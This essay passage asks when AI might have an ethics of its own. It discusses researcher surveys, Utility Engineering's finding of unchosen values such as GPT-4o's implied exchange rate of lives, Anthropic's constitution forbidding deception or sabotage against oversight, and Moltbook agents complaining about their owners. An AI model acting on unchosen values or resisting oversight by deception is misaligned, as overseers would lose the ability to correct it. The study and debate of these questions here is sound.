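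These dates are little direct evidence of when AI might have an ethics of its own, because a digital mind could have experiences but no moral views, as is true of cows as far as anyone knows. The forecasts matter more if, as Rob Sparrow holds, a moral agent must be capable of remorse. A machine that can't feel anything can't feel remorse, so on Sparrow's view a full moral agent can't arrive before a machine with experiences does. Someone who accepts both this view and the surveys' medians should put the chance of a full moral agent by 2050 at no more than 50%. Formosa and Ryan's definition doesn't require consciousness, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

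Dreksler and colleagues asked whether an AI would need subjective experience to serve as a fair judge at least as well as a skilled human. Among the researchers, 33% said yes and 61% said no, while 61% of the public said yes and 33% said no. Of the researchers, 31% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be able to behave more morally towards people than AI without it, and 34% disagreed.

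When asked to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, 74% of the researchers agreed that it should be held accountable for its actions, but only 29% agreed that it should have the autonomy to act freely, outside the control of others. Many researchers therefore seem to want such an AI to be accountable without being free. This is hard to make sense of, because we usually blame people less for what they do under someone else's control.

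Respondents to the same questionnaire chose the earliest year in which an AI would more likely than not be able to have desires and preferences, act on them, form intentions and decide freely. This is close to the missing date, but a machine could have desires and act on them without any idea of right and wrong. Respondents also had only four options, 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never", which are too coarse for a forecast.

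In the summer of 2020, Pew Research Center and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center asked 602 technologists, researchers, policy leaders and activists whether most AI systems would use ethical principles focused on the public good by 2030, and 68% said no. According to the organisers' 2021 report, most respondents feared that AI would go on mainly serving profit and social control, so they were judging the companies and governments that build it. A system that follows its designers' principles has its designers' ethics, whether or not those principles serve the public, so the poll is not a forecast of AI having an ethics of its own. The organisers describe the sample as nonrandom and the poll as nonscientific.

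### Values that nobody chose

In the weakest sense, AI probably has an ethics of its own already, because training data contains judgements that a system's developers never considered. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Its categories come from a 1980s hierarchy of words that includes "harlot" and "slattern". A model trained on those labels could learn to sort pictures of women into insulting categories even though no engineer decided that it should. This is a very minimal kind of value, since the model only applies a label and doesn't pursue anything.

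Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for something more like a system of values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described two possible outcomes to a language model, made it choose the one it preferred, and repeated this for many pairs. They put each question in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first. They then gave every outcome a score, called its utility, so that the scores predicted the model's choices as well as possible:

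chance of choosing A over B = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability. When two outcomes have the same average utility, the formula gives 50%.

No set of scores would predict a model's choices well if the model chose at random or constantly contradicted itself. Mazeika and colleagues found that the scores fitted larger models' choices better, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. It seems very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI, which made the model, chose that value.

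Critics objected that the result depends on forcing the model to choose. A model that doesn't care which country's citizens survive still has to name one, and any slight habit in its answers will then look like a preference. The method can also turn a slight preference into a dramatic exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved:

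utility of saving N lives = a × ln N + b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.2 for both countries, that b is 0.5 higher for Japan, and that the combined variation in the answers is 1. When the model has to choose between one Japanese life and one American life, it picks the Japanese life Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the time. But the number of American lives that has the same utility as one Japanese life is

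e^(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 12

The model's answers lean moderately to one side when the choice is one life against another. They also change little with the number of lives, so the estimated value comes out at twelve lives to one. People's survey answers about saving lives are often insensitive to numbers too, and we don't usually conclude that they would sacrifice twelve people for one.

The experiment is good evidence that language models have leanings no one chose for them, but much weaker evidence that they have values they would act on. To test for such values, researchers would have to see whether the same preferences guide a model's decisions in real tasks, where nobody has asked it to compare lives.

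### Moral conclusions of a machine's own

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice on everyday dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. On average, they rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But readers may have been responding partly to the writing, and the model had been trained on an enormous amount of human advice about similar problems. It is also possible to give excellent advice without having any new moral ideas.

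A machine can also differ from human experts without being original. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetically they presented the defendant and how closely the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy swayed the judges, whereas precedent swayed GPT-4o, and the researchers couldn't get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions. But the belief that judges should stick to the law and ignore their sympathies is old and widely held.

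Stronger evidence would be a moral conclusion that appears nowhere in a model's training data and that people come to accept after hearing the argument for it. But this would be much harder to confirm than a discovery in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, even one that nobody understands, but no program can do the same for an argument that farming animals is wrong. If nobody could follow such an argument, people couldn't tell whether the machine was right.

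In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out in detail how it wants its models to approach such questions. Anthropic also uses the document in training. It mostly asks Claude to use good judgement and sets only a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. It wants Claude to treat moral questions with the rigour and humility that people bring to open questions in science. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, even if Anthropic asks. But it must not use deception or sabotage to resist human oversight, and for now the constitution generally ranks this kind of safety above Claude's other ethical judgements.

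The constitution also allows that Claude may come to understand ethics better than people do, and expresses the hope that Claude will then persuade them by legitimate argument. But the document asks Claude to keep its behaviour conventional and to treat a conclusion that conflicts seriously with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This is a sensible precaution while nobody can distinguish a moral insight from an error. If the training works, observers should therefore expect to find any new moral conclusions in Claude's arguments and rarely in its actions.

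Claude's good behaviour under this constitution does not prove that it has an ethics of its own. Anthropic chose the values and trained Claude towards them. Parents choose values for their children too, but we consider an adult's values her own once she has examined them and could have rejected them. Nobody has yet shown that a model has done this. A model's statement that it endorses its values is not enough, because training can produce that statement whether or not the model has examined them.

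### Rules that machines set for one another

A group of machines that made rules, criticised members who broke them, and followed them even to their own disadvantage would look more like a community of moral agents. Moltbook, a social network launched in late January 2026, seemed for a few days to host such a group. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, complained about their owners, and founded a joke religion about lobsters. Screenshots spread quickly, and some viewers thought they showed the start of a machine society.

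People had a great deal to do with it. Owners set up the agents, wrote the descriptions of their personalities, and could tell them what to post. The security company Wiz found that anyone could post while pretending to be an agent, because the site had no way of checking. Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or

1,500,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 88

agents for each owner. A popular opinion on the site could therefore have been the opinion of a few people with many accounts. Even the posts that no person had dictated came from models that had read countless human forums and stories about robots, so it is unsurprising that they wrote like rebellious robots on a forum.

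Moltbook was a poor place to look for machine norms because nobody could separate the agents' contributions from their owners', so it doesn't show that machines are unable to develop them. In a better experiment, researchers would record every instruction, give the agents no personalities, and put agents at a disadvantage for following whatever rules they agreed on.

Even agents that passed this test would not satisfy everyone. One of the ethicists in Martinho and colleagues' study wrote that a full ethical agent would have to grow up among people and keep developing through its relationships with them. If that is right, no machine could be a full ethical agent on the day its training ended, however intelligent it was. Others would want to know whether the machine felt anything, which may be very hard to find out. The median AI researcher in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought there was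 only a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience.

### Why a test score cannot settle the matter

AI researchers measure most kinds of progress with benchmarks, which combine a set of problems with a way of marking the answers. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can make a benchmark for ethics, because whoever marks the answers has to decide in advance which ones are morally right. If so, nobody can announce the date on which a model passed a test of machine ethics.

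Researchers have often used moral dilemmas such as the runaway trolley to test machines' ethics. A machine that always aims for the best consequences would divert the trolley and would also push a man off a bridge to stop it. A follower of Kant would refuse to push him, because that would be using him merely as a means. Philosophers invented such cases to show where moral theories and people's intuitions conflict, so these dilemmas make especially poor tests.

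Suppose Kantian and consequentialist ethics agree on 90 of the 100 questions in a test. A machine that applied Kant's theory with perfect consistency would score 100 if a Kantian wrote the answers and 90 if a consequentialist did. The lower score would show only that the machine followed a different theory from the examiner's.

Ordinary benchmarks contain mistakes too. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a finding that an average of 3.3% of the labels in some of the most widely used datasets are wrong. But when a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", anyone can look at the picture and correct the label. Two people who disagree about pushing the man have nothing comparable to check. Benchmarks of ethics therefore assume that objective moral truths exist and that the benchmarks' designers know them.

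Someone who believes in moral truths could reply that an answer may be correct even if nobody can prove it, and that some cases are easy. A machine that recommends torturing children for amusement has failed, whatever moral theory its examiner holds. Testing machines on easy cases would help catch dangerous ones, but it would not measure whether a machine has an ethics of its own, because a machine could pass by repeating what nearly everyone already believes.

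On harder questions, a machine with original moral views would score lower on an ethics benchmark. If the ancient Greeks had written one, a machine that condemned slavery would have lost marks for it. A modern machine that had discovered something about ethics would also disagree with today's answers, but so would a machine that was wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni suggest talking about "values" instead of "ethics", since people then have to say whose values they mean. A benchmark can measure how closely a machine agrees with a particular group of people, which is almost the opposite of measuring how far it has reached moral views of its own.

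### How to derive a date

Anyone who still wants a number can combine two others:

chance of an ethics of its own by a given year = chance of human-level AI by that year × chance that such AI would have an ethics of its own by then

For human-level AI we can use the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could outdo people at every task. If such machines had a 30% chance of an ethics of their own, the result would be

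0.5 × 0.3 = 15%

by 2047. If the chance were 90%, the result would be 45%.

The survey figure is uncertain, but the 30% and the 90% are illustrations with no data behind them. Replacing them with 2% or 99% would not contradict any experiment or survey.

The choice between them even decides whether there is a median date to give. At 30%, the product can never reach 50%, even when human-level AI is certain, so there is no such date. At 90%, the product reaches 50% when the chance of human-level AI reaches

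0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 56%

which on the survey's figures would happen some time after 2047.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a machine acquires an ethics of its own before AI reaches human level, which would raise the total. This omission makes the result meaningless for values that nobody chose, since AI systems may already have such values.

People's estimates of the probability that human-level AI would be a full moral agent would depend mainly on their philosophy. Formosa and Ryan could put it close to 100%, because a machine that outdid people at every task would presumably also make moral judgements and act on them. Sparrow would put it close to zero for the foreseeable future, because he doesn't think such a machine would be capable of remorse. Their estimates could differ this much even if they agreed about when human-level AI will arrive, and faster progress in AI wouldn't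 bring them closer.
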